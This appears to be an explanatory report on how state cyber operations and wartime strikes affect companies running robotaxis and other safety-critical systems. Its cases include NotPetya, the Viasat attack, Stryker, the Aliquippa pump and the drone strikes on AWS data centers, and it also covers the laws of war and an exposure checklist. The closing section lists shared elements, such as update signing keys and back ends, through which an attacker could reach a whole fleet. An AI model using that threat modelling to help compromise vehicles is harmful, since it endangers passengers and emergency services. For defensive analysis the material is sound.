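# State cyber conflict and the companies that deploy autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical systems

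## How driverless fleets work and what states do in cyberspace

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Passengers order it with a phone app and ride in the back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. All of them depend on computers that Waymo runs elsewhere, and foreign governments are among those who break into company computers. Sometimes they do so because of a conflict with another state. A company that is harmed by such a conflict but takes no part in it is a bystander firm.

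Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Driverless cars, many medical products, and industrial controllers (the small computers that open valves and run pumps in waterworks and factories) all qualify. Cloud data centers, which rent out computing to other firms, are a less obvious case. An outage at a data center hurts nobody directly, but a hospital or a taxi fleet may be relying on it to operate.

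Connectivity and automation are separate properties of a car, though they often overlap (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication*, 2025). A connected vehicle exchanges data with outside systems, as many ordinary new cars do. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The engineering body SAE grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere). At Level 2, the human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the system drives but may hand control back to the human. At Level 4, where robotaxis operate, the system must cope with its own failures, though only within a set area and set conditions. In *Computers on Wheels* (2022), Blumenthal and Csernatoni expected that a human would have to stand ready to retake control "for the foreseeable future", but robotaxis have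 no such human.

### One trip, link by link

A passenger's order goes first to the back end, the company's servers that send vehicles updates, commands, maps and permissions. The back end passes the order to a car over the mobile phone network. Waymo tells its riders that the car plans its route from stored maps before it sets off and changes the route on the way if it has to.

Satellite positioning gives the car a rough location, but the signal fades in tunnels and between tall buildings, so Waymo does not rely on it alone. Its cars carry detailed maps of lane markings, curbs and signs, and Waymo says the car matches these with what its sensors detect to work out exactly where it is. The sensors are cameras (29 of them on the Jaguar model), radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A computer on board identifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and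 chooses speed and steering. A second computer runs in the background and stops the car if the first one fails, and the car does all of this without waiting for a message from outside.

If the car then meets a road closure that its map does not show, it may ask for remote assistance, which is advice from a worker who can see what the car's cameras see. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American operators how they use such workers. Their replies are unusually detailed, but self-reported. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the trucking company's specialists can only advise and cannot control steering, brakes or accelerator. Most of the others answered similarly. Waymo added that it has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.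 Tesla allows its staff to drive a car directly as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a second-hand source, Baidu and WeRide use full remote driving in China.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it had about 70 of these workers on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. Half of its agents were in the Philippines. The ratio works on a normal day because a request lasts seconds and the car usually resolves the problem before the worker responds. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, which Markey's office criticized in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

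In the letter that MLex published with *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey also warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas center might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That looks overstated for Waymo, since its remote workers have no steering wheel and the car can reject advice it judges unsafe. But it may not always do so. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of Waymo, more usefully asks in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe, whatever the assistant is called.

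The update link can affect more vehicles than any adviser can. An over-the-air update is new software sent to a vehicle by radio instead of installed at a workshop. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Recalls used to require thousands of garage visits, but this one is a software fix, so the cars stay in service, as Hogan explained in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. An intruder able to issue an update could reach the same cars. Researchers have repeatedly hacked single vehicles, but the larger danger for an operator is a fleet-wide compromise, an attack that affects many vehicles at once through something they share.

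At the end of a shift, the car returns to a depot to charge. The charger supplies power and, on common designs, exchanges data with the car, so it is another link to the vehicle. Operators have written far less about this link than about remote staff.

California's regulator treats most of this as part of what cyber security should protect. In a January 2026 draft of its rules, the California DMV (2026) defined cyber security to cover the vehicle's "supporting infrastructure", including communications, back-end logistics and remote assistance systems. The state adopted its final rules in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

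### When a link fails and nobody is at the wheel

A car of this design needs none of its outside links to get round the next corner. Staying in service is another matter.

| Link | What it carries | If it fails during a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Approximate location | A car that matches maps with sensors can drive on |
| Mobile network | All traffic between car and company | The car looks for a place to pull over, then waits |
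| Back end | Trip orders, permissions, maps, updates | New trips stop; a car on the road should still be able to pull over |
| Map and software updates | New versions | Little at first; the stored versions slowly go out of date |
| Remote assistance | Advice on unclear scenes | The car handles most scenes alone and may stop at one it cannot resolve |
| Charging | Power, often data | Nothing until batteries run low; then the fleet shrinks over some hours |

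The mobile network matters most here, partly because operators program their cars to treat a lost connection as a reason to stop. Motional's cars make a controlled stop if the link drops while a worker is helping them, Nuro's come to a "safe state" on a total loss of connection, and Waymo's drive on until they find somewhere to pull over. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition, which is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. The cars need the link to do their job, but on the companies' account they do not need it to avoid a collision. Markey's staff are therefore half right to read this behavior as an admission that the cars depend on their remote helpers.

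Stopping is a sensible response for one car, but many cars stopping at once can hold up emergency services, as happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Occasionally, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and cars sat in the road waiting for an answer. City officials, using the company's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports over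 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car can stop several times, so the number of separate cars may well have been lower. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Nobody had attacked the cars, and they may not have malfunctioned. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suggested several possible explanations. One was that the loss of communications contributed, since the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Another was that operators lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests once they outnumber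 the staff, which is close to the explanation Waymo gave three days later. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a jam that is hard to clear if the software treats each car as a separate problem.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the SAE standard should set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not have is arguably a Level 3 system rather than a Level 4 one. Waymo warns riders that the car may stop in the road if the system determines that this is safest. That may be safest for the passenger, but it could hold up an ambulance behind the car.

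Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service also halted in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation the next day (Reuters, 2026). Passengers were stranded for hours. No one reported injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

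A human driver can deal with many faults that would strand an empty car. If a connected car loses its data link, the driver loses live traffic reports and perhaps the music, but keeps driving. If the engine cuts out, the driver steers to the curb or gets out and waves traffic past. An empty car has no one to do this, so a fault that would be a nuisance to a driver turns the car into an obstacle that someone has to come and move. Human drivers also fail one at a time, whereas several thousand cars that run the same software and rely on the same 70 people for help can fail in the same minute for the same reason, which is what an attacker would look for.

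### What states do in cyberspace

In a state-backed cyber operation, a state or a group acting for it uses computers to disrupt, damage or spy on someone else's systems. These operations vary considerably in their purpose and in the danger they pose to a fleet.

Spying is the routine state activity in cyberspace. A robotaxi company holds trip records that show who visits whom, and camera footage of every street its cars use. A spy who copies these wants the service to keep running, and so has good reason not to interfere with the cars.

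States also break into systems to gain access they could use later if a crisis comes. The intruder secures a way back in and then does nothing more. In February 2024, American agencies warned that hackers backed by China had done this in the networks of US energy, water and transport organizations. China denied it. The first steps are the same as in spying, so a security team that discovers an intruder in its update servers often cannot tell whether the aim is to collect information or to keep access for later.

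Disruption stops a service for a time and leaves the equipment intact. An attacker can flood servers with traffic until they no longer respond, or lock staff out of their own accounts. Destruction erases data or breaks machines, as the Stuxnet code, discovered in 2010, did to centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The usual ranking of destruction well above disruption is less reliable for vehicles, because an attack that takes a fleet's back end offline for an evening could leave undamaged cars standing in front of fire stations.

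Spillover is damage from a cyber operation to systems the attackers did not target. It can happen because malicious code that spreads by itself infects machines regardless of who owns them, and because many organizations share the same suppliers and data centers.

Governments often conduct cyber operations through proxies. Some are military or intelligence units posing as independent hackers. Others are private contractors, criminal gangs that a government tolerates as long as they rob foreigners, or volunteers who pick targets from a list that officials post online. These proxies bring skill and numbers, but they also let the state deny involvement and make it harder to establish who is responsible. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a private group's act counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions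 or under its direction or control. Merely tolerating the group generally doesn't meet that test, although the disruption to a firm whose cars have stopped is much the same.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, to the standard that a government, court or insurer requires. Investigators usually start with the malicious code and the servers behind it, and compare both with earlier cases. A match may point to a known group. Tying that group to a government is harder, because the best evidence tends to come from intercepted messages or human informants, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to disclose. Attackers complicate attribution by routing their traffic through third countries, using tools that other groups also use, and planting false clues. For example, the code that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea.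 The American and British governments publicly blamed Russian military intelligence more than two years later, and Russia denied it.

An operator does not have two years to find out why its cars stopped. Its staff have to clear the streets that evening, even if they do not know whether the cause is a bad update, a failed phone network or a foreign army.

### Who decides and who gets hurt

The operator decides how many cars a single server can command, what a car does when it loses contact, and how many people are ready to retrieve stopped cars. A government, which may be at war with someone else, decides whether to attack, when, and with how much effort. Passengers, cyclists behind the cars and patients in ambulances are put in danger by these decisions but have no part in them. The same is true in the other civilian cases, where a patient whose hospital cannot get its equipment did not choose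 the supplier's network or the supplier's enemies.

It would be unreasonable to expect a taxi company to keep a determined intelligence service out of its systems forever. But the company decides what its cars will do after a break-in when it designs the fleet, so it is much more reasonable to ask about that.

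## How a company is drawn into a conflict between states

Since 2017, conflicts between states have reached uninvolved companies in four ways. Malicious code has spread far beyond the country the attackers meant to hurt. Hackers have targeted firms because of their nationality or their customers. They have also attacked machines because of where the manufacturer was based. In March 2026, drones struck data centers where many firms rented computers. A company may be exposed to only one of these risks, so it has to check for each.

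### Spillover from an attack on someone else

In 2017 many businesses in Ukraine filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. That spring, according to Andy Greenberg's account for Wired, reproduced by the security company ISSP, Russian military hackers took over the update servers of the program's maker, Linkos Group. This gave them a hidden way into thousands of computers. On June 27 they used it to release NotPetya, code that copied itself from machine to machine and made the data on each one unreadable. The first computers were infected because they accepted updates from a supplier's server, and a robotaxi relies on its back end in a similar way.

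The security firm ESET put 80% of NotPetya's damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Outside Ukraine, the malware disrupted 17 of the Danish shipping company Maersk's 76 ports, according to Longreads (2018), and Fortune (2018) put Maersk's bill for replacing tens of thousands of computers at up to $300 million. Greenberg traced Maersk's infection to a single computer in its Odesa office. In western Pennsylvania, the two hospitals of Heritage Valley Health System lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and their administrative systems for almost a month. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined loss of Heritage Valley, the parcel firm TNT Express and a large American drug maker at nearly $1 billion. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10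 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The drug maker Merck then fought its insurers in court for years over who should pay.

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the code had also infected Russian computers, but this is weak evidence of its innocence because the code spread by itself. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but no court has tried the case.

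The Viasat attack was much narrower than NotPetya but still crossed borders. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network run by the American company Viasat. According to The Record, American and European officials say the aim was to stop Ukraine's government and military from communicating. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

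One of the firms affected was Enercon, a German wind turbine maker, which told The Stack that it could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 turbines in central Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database maintained by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, records that the outage lasted several weeks. Enercon said at the time that the turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, although some reports describe them as malfunctioning. The turbines lost their communications link, which they can run without, but a robotaxi fleet that lost its link would soon pull over.

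Maersk and Enercon were harmed because each shared a program or a network with the real target, not because either had offended anyone. A company can be harmed this way even if it stays out of politics.

### Attack over nationality or alleged ties

Stryker, a Michigan company with about 56,000 employees, makes hospital beds, implants and surgical robots. On March 11, 2026, eleven days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, its staff found that computers and phones had been erased. A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and described the attack as retaliation for a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, according to AFP's *Iran hacking group claims attack on US medical company* (2026).

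The hackers used the remote-erase function in Stryker's own Microsoft Intune system across the company, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. Companies use Intune to manage staff devices centrally. A robotaxi operator's back end has comparable control over its cars.

Handala's account of what happened is unreliable, though parts of it have been confirmed by the US government and by the press, including Cybersecurity Dive and SecurityWeek's *US Confirms Handala Link to Iran Government Amid Takedown of Hackers’ Sites*. Insurance Journal's *Stryker Attack Mirrors Tactics Used in Iran‑Aligned Hacks* (2026) covers a second claim by the group, about the payments company Verifone.

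| Subject | What Handala claimed | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Devices erased | More than 200,000 systems | Thousands, according to Cybersecurity Dive and SecurityWeek; The Record gives over 200,000, the attackers' own figure |
| Data taken | 50 terabytes | The Record says the group posted stolen company data; no outside confirmation of the amount |
| Reach | Offices shut in 79 countries | Stryker confirmed a global disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping |
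| Verifone | A second successful attack | Verifone denied any breach, as Insurance Journal reported |
| Identity | An independent pro-Palestinian group | The US government says Iran's intelligence ministry controls Handala's websites |

The US government first officially linked Handala to Iran on March 19, when the Justice Department seized four websites. The FBI's evidence included shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. This evidence links the ministry firmly to the publicity and somewhat less directly to the intrusion.

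Early statements from Stryker, the victim, also needed correcting. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware, but on March 23 the company said investigators had found a malicious file that helped the intruders hide, though it could not spread.

Stryker maintained that its medical products were safe, and nobody has shown otherwise, but the attack still affected patients. Hospitals postponed some operations that needed custom implants because shipments were late. In Maryland, some hospitals cut their connections to Stryker for fear of infection, and prosecutors said clinicians had to rely on radio consultation and verbal descriptions instead. Some of the harm therefore came from customers protecting themselves. A city could cause similar disruption by ordering a fleet of autonomous vehicles off the road while they still worked.

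In its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), Stryker said it was fully operational by April 9 and acknowledged a material effect on first-quarter results. MedTech Dive reported that in the summer the company was still catching up on bed orders.

Stryker had bought an Israeli company, OrthoSpace, in 2019, and the Pentagon had awarded Stryker a $450 million contract for medical devices in 2025, as Insurance Journal noted. Handala cited the Israeli connection as its reason for the attack. But attackers often choose a target because it is easy to break into and find a reason afterwards, and Handala may have done the same. A company can do little about this beyond recognizing that ties as ordinary as Stryker's are enough for a pretext.

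### Attack over a supplier's nationality

The water authority in Aliquippa, a small town near Pittsburgh, had even less to do with the Middle East. On November 25, 2023, seven weeks into the war between Israel and Hamas, hackers disabled a controller at one of its pumping stations. The controller was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and the hackers left a message on its screen declaring all Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing.

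American and Israeli agencies attributed the campaign to hackers affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The hackers, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers, compromised at least 75 controllers, including at least 34 in the American water sector. Many of the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had their factory passwords. In County Mayo, Ireland, an attack on the same make of equipment left about 180 homes without water for two days.

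The attackers targeted Aliquippa because of a controller it had bought, probably for its price and features. Its owners, customers and nationality were irrelevant. A driverless car contains chips, cameras and software from dozens of firms in many countries, and few operators could list all of them from memory. Basic precautions would have stopped most of the water attacks, which is somewhat encouraging, but a skilled intruder could use the same pretext to attack better-protected equipment.

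### Drones against shared buildings

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, suffered damage the same morning, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon confirmed that the Emirati sites were "directly struck" and said a drone had landed near the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Fires broke out, the power failed, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

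Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of data centers, called availability zones, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*), so a customer that had spread its servers over two zones could have lost both. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region, as did ride-hailing services, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The digital rights group SMEX records further Iranian attacks that damaged Amazon's Bahrain facilities in March and April, and says Amazon expects full restoration to take months.

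Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran targeted the Bahrain site deliberately and wanted to find out what part such centers played in its enemies' military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on Fars's statement, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Nobody outside the companies and armies concerned knows whether any military work was running in the three buildings, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew.

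American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed data centers too, hitting at least two in Tehran on March 5, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

### Iran's lists of American companies

On March 11, the day of the Stryker attack, Iran threatened 29 offices and data centers in the Middle East. They belonged to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. The Intercept (2026) reported that Iranian media labeled the sites "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

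A longer list followed on March 31, when the IRGC named 18 companies as legitimate targets. The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) gives that number but names 19 companies. The list now included Tesla, Intel, Apple, Boeing and the bank JPMorgan Chase, along with G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The IRGC accused American technology firms of helping to find and track people for assassination. It threatened to destroy one facility for every further killing, and told staff and anyone within a kilometer to leave.

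Several of the listed companies matter to driverless vehicles:

- Tesla builds connected cars and runs its own robotaxi service.
- Alphabet is the parent of both Google and Waymo.
- Nvidia sells the computers that many automated vehicles carry, and the chips on which developers train driving software.
- Intel is the main shareholder in Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that supplies chips and cameras for driver assistance and automated driving.
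- Amazon owns the robotaxi company Zoox.
- Bayanat, then a G42 company, began robotaxi trials in Abu Dhabi in 2021.

None of this appears among Iran's stated reasons. The Next Web found Tesla's inclusion hard to explain in military terms and suspected that Iran wanted to apply as much economic pressure as possible. In Anadolu Agency's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Tehran sees a company that serves both the Pentagon and a Dubai bank as "a single target". If he is right, a robotaxi subsidiary gets little protection from having no military customers of its own.

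The IRGC's deadline expired on the evening of April 1. The Financial Times reported another strike on Amazon's operations in Bahrain that day, but Truthdig knew of no attack on the other companies and thought Iran might be bluffing. Two days later, an Iranian general threatened to attack OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The lists therefore show which firms Iran wanted to frighten, but not whether it had the means or the intention to hit each one.

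### States and moving vehicles

Intelligence services have been interested in cars for over a decade. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published internal CIA documents, which it called Vault 7. They included notes from a 2014 meeting at which a CIA branch listed vehicle systems among possible areas of work. The notes contain no stated purpose for this work. WikiLeaks added in its own commentary that control of a car would permit nearly undetectable assassinations, and later accounts have often attributed that idea to the CIA. Posky, in *Russian Porsches Have Stopped Working, Digital Security Vulnerabilities Faulted*, describes a CIA program to hack cars for assassinations or "widespread chaos", which is considerably more than the notes support.

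Posky mainly discusses an episode from late 2025, when hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start after losing contact with their satellite-based anti-theft system. Some owners got them running again by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. Russian commentators suspected a Western attack, but a technical fault would also explain the failures, and no public evidence has settled the cause. The episode shows that losing one service can immobilize parked cars across a country.

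Vehicles also interest spies because they carry cameras. In May 2025, American and allied agencies reported that Russian military intelligence had tried to gain access to cameras near Ukraine's borders to track aid shipments. A robotaxi fleet has far more cameras, and they move. Western governments are suspicious of Chinese-made vehicles partly because they fear this kind of spying.

No government, court or manufacturer has publicly attributed the crash of a moving road vehicle to a state cyber operation. Researchers have shown that a moving car can be attacked remotely, so technical difficulty is not the only obstacle. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because crash investigators do not routinely search wrecks for malicious code and an intelligence service would be unlikely to announce a success. An attack that crashed many cars on one day would be much harder to miss,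 so it is fairly safe to say that none has happened.

### When a civilian object becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight, and it binds the side that started the war and the side it attacked equally. An armed conflict between states begins once one engages in hostilities with another. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* therefore concludes that Iran's strikes put it in armed conflict with both the Emirates and Bahrain, regardless of its dispute with the United States.

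Attackers may aim only at military objectives, and every object that is not a military objective is civilian. There is no intermediate class for things that are important, expensive or American. An object becomes a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test at the time of the attack:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
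2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, wholly or partly, offers a definite military advantage.

The definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law. "Use" means what the object is doing now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it, based on evidence that would convince a reasonable commander. The advantage must also be military, so damaging a rival's stock market or pressuring its government to negotiate does not count.

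Whether a warehouse is a lawful target depends partly on how it is used. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones reportedly hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. Ukraine's president said the warehouses supplied drone components. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that a warehouse regularly passing parts to the military would meet the first half of the test. A warehouse that only stocked electronics that someone might someday put in a drone would remain civilian. The same reasoning applies to a depot of robotaxis with powerful onboard computers. An attacker also has to judge each object separately, so one Wildberries warehouse could be a lawful target while another was not.

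Lawyers often use the term "dual-use" for an object with both military and civilian uses, though the term has no legal force. Under the prevailing view, military use of any part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. Even then, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions also requires the attacker to check the target and to choose less harmful means where feasible.

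Governments disagree about which civilian harm an attacker must weigh. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one military objective, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that an attacker must count it. Both sides count harm to people, including indirect deaths that the attacker could have foreseen. Mere inconvenience does not count. It remains unsettled whether the loss of a service can count when nothing physical breaks, which is the harm a cloud customer usually suffers.

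A separate test applies to employees. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's interpretation, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people and property, must cause that harm directly, and must aim to help one side against the other. Hickey, Glick and two colleagues at the law firm Mayer Brown warn in *In the Line of Fire* (2026) that an aggressive adversary might treat staff who refine AI models for choosing military targets as direct participants. Guiding a stopped taxi around roadworks falls far short of the test.

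### Below the threshold of war

Most state hacking takes place outside any armed conflict, where the two-part test does not apply. The United States and Iran were not openly at war when the pump controller in Aliquippa failed. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force still applied, as did the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Since 2015, states have also agreed under non-binding norms not to damage critical infrastructure that serves the public.

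Lawyers judge whether a cyber operation amounts to force mainly by its consequences, such as how severe they were and how directly they followed, but there is no agreed threshold. An operation that drove cars into pedestrians would almost certainly count as force, while one that stopped a fleet for an evening probably would not, even if it delayed an ambulance. States can do a good deal of damage without clearly using force, and the usual response is an indictment or sanctions, which neither compensate the company nor restore its service.

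### The test on two companies

If two banks and an army rent space in the same data center, the building's status depends on what the army uses it for. If the army keeps only the personnel files of park rangers there, the building makes no effective contribution to military action and stays civilian. If the army stores intelligence or runs targeting software there, the building meets the first part of the test. It will usually meet the second part too, because destroying it would give the enemy an advantage by hindering the army's operations. Copies elsewhere would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

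The building containing the banks' servers is then a military objective. An American or Israeli commander could leave those servers out of the proportionality calculation. A commander following the ICRC would have to count them and ask whether a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the army's servers alone, would be enough. Under either view, customers' inability to check their balances would not count. A lawful attack could therefore destroy all the banks' servers there because the building also held the army's servers, which the banks did not know about.

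A robotaxi firm's parent may sell cloud services to a military, and Waymo is roughly in this position. Google is one of four companies on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, and Moffet and Travers also list Google deals with Israel and NATO. As most states read the law, the cars and depots remain civilian despite the parent's contracts, because an object's status depends on the service it performs itself, and driving commuters is not a military service.

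An attacker might argue that the parent company's profits sustain the enemy's war. The United States has gone further than any other government towards accepting such arguments. It counts "war-sustaining" objects, typically oil for export, as possible targets, though most states reject that view. Even on the American view, taxi fares are a weak example, since they contribute little to a state's capacity to fight.

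The answer would change in two cases. If the robotaxi firm ran its back end in the same building as the parent's military customers, an attacker might lawfully hit that building and stop every car that depended on it. The attacker would have to weigh any deaths it could foresee from stranded cars blocking ambulances, although outsiders rarely know which services a data center supports. If the firm supplied an army with live camera footage of streets, the servers handling that footage, and perhaps some of the cars, could become military objectives because of that use. The firm can choose where to run its back end and whether to supply footage, but it doesn't control its parent's sales.

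### The dispute over the Amazon strikes

Moffet and Travers, of Queen's University Belfast, think the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers were likely war crimes. They see no public sign that the data centers did military work. They also argue that a drone cannot pick out one server among many, so the attack might be indiscriminate even if some servers were in military use. Boulanin, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), also thought it very likely that the site was purely civilian and the strike unlawful.

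Iran says the centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, and the claim has some basis. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, reportedly including an AI model that it used for intelligence during this war. Delays in sending data over long distances also give armies a reason to compute near the battlefield. Scholars who spoke to The Intercept argued that a cloud that a military runs on can become a target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) agrees that heavy military use would make a serious case, but finds that the public record does not establish such use for these buildings.

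Just Security gives reasons to doubt that it could. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. The article reaches no final verdict because too little information is public. It more firmly rejects Iran's stated purpose as a justification, because an attacker must establish that something is a military objective before striking it and cannot strike in order to find out.

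On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful. Under the prevailing rule, an object is presumed civilian when there is doubt, and Iran has published nothing to overcome that presumption. Proof that the buildings hosted military workloads would reopen the question, though proportionality would still be an obstacle to finding the strikes lawful. The law may determine who is responsible for the damage, but Amazon's customers lost service whether or not the strikes were lawful.

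### An exposure checklist

A company can work through the questions below before it enters a market, and a regulator or city can ask for the answers.

| Factor | What to establish | What raises exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | Which governments are in conflict with it, and whether they have attacked its companies | Open war, or an official threat against its firms |
| Owners | Who holds large stakes, and what the parent and sister companies sell | A parent with military contracts; a subsidiary in a country at war |
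| Customers | Whether any army, police force or intelligence service buys services or data | Defense contracts; live camera or location data for a military |
| Suppliers | Where the makers of chips, sensors and software are based, and which can send updates | A maker from a country at war; a small supplier with access to every vehicle |
| Places of operation | Where offices, depots, remote staff and data centers are | Sites within range of missiles or drones; local software connected to the global network |
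| Shared infrastructure | Which cloud regions, mobile networks and satellites the service needs, and who else uses them | Military users in the same buildings; all backups in one region |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because cloud companies do not publish client lists, and work can move between buildings without a customer noticing. A company can still ask its provider in writing whether military work runs in the same buildings as its own, and should assume that it may if the provider will not answer. Hickey and colleagues recommend separating military from civilian work where feasible and telling host governments and potential adversaries that a site is civilian. They concede that separation is often impractical. Publicizing a site's civilian status also tells an attacker where the site is.

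A company whose answers reveal no risk factors can still be attacked, because some attackers choose the easiest victim. The answers also go out of date quickly. Operators suspended robotaxi services in Dubai during the war, though the city had looked like an excellent market a few months before. Iran threatened Tesla on March 31, after leaving it out of the threats it made against other companies on March 11.

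## Finding what could give an attacker many vehicles at once

A state gains little by hacking a single robotaxi, unless the car is carrying someone the state wants to follow or kill. One crash looks like an accident, and hacking the next car takes the same work again. A state that wants to disrupt a city needs to hack many cars at once, so it will look for something they share.

Spies have the same incentive to look for a single flaw that exposes many vehicles. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that data from around 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas was exposed online for several months in 2024, including precise locations and owners' home addresses. Ethical hackers examined the flaw after a tip from a whistleblower. It was in one cloud service, so a spy could have collected the data without breaking into each car.

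### What the cars have in common

An attacker can use a shared element to send something harmful to the cars that rely on it, or can disable it so that those cars stop. Disabling it usually takes less skill, because the attacker does not have to understand the cars.

| Shared element | What it normally does | Which vehicles it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Back end | Sends trip orders, permissions and commands | Every car registered with it |
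| Update signing key | Proves to a car that new software is genuine | Every car that trusts the key, often a whole model line |
| Communication module | Connects the car to the mobile network | Every car with that module, often across several brands |
| Contractors | Maintain software, maps, depots and accounts | Whatever their accounts allow |
| Remote assistance | Advises cars on unclear scenes | Any car that asks, usually one at a time |
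| Satellite positioning | Supplies location and precise time | Every receiver in an area, whoever owns it |

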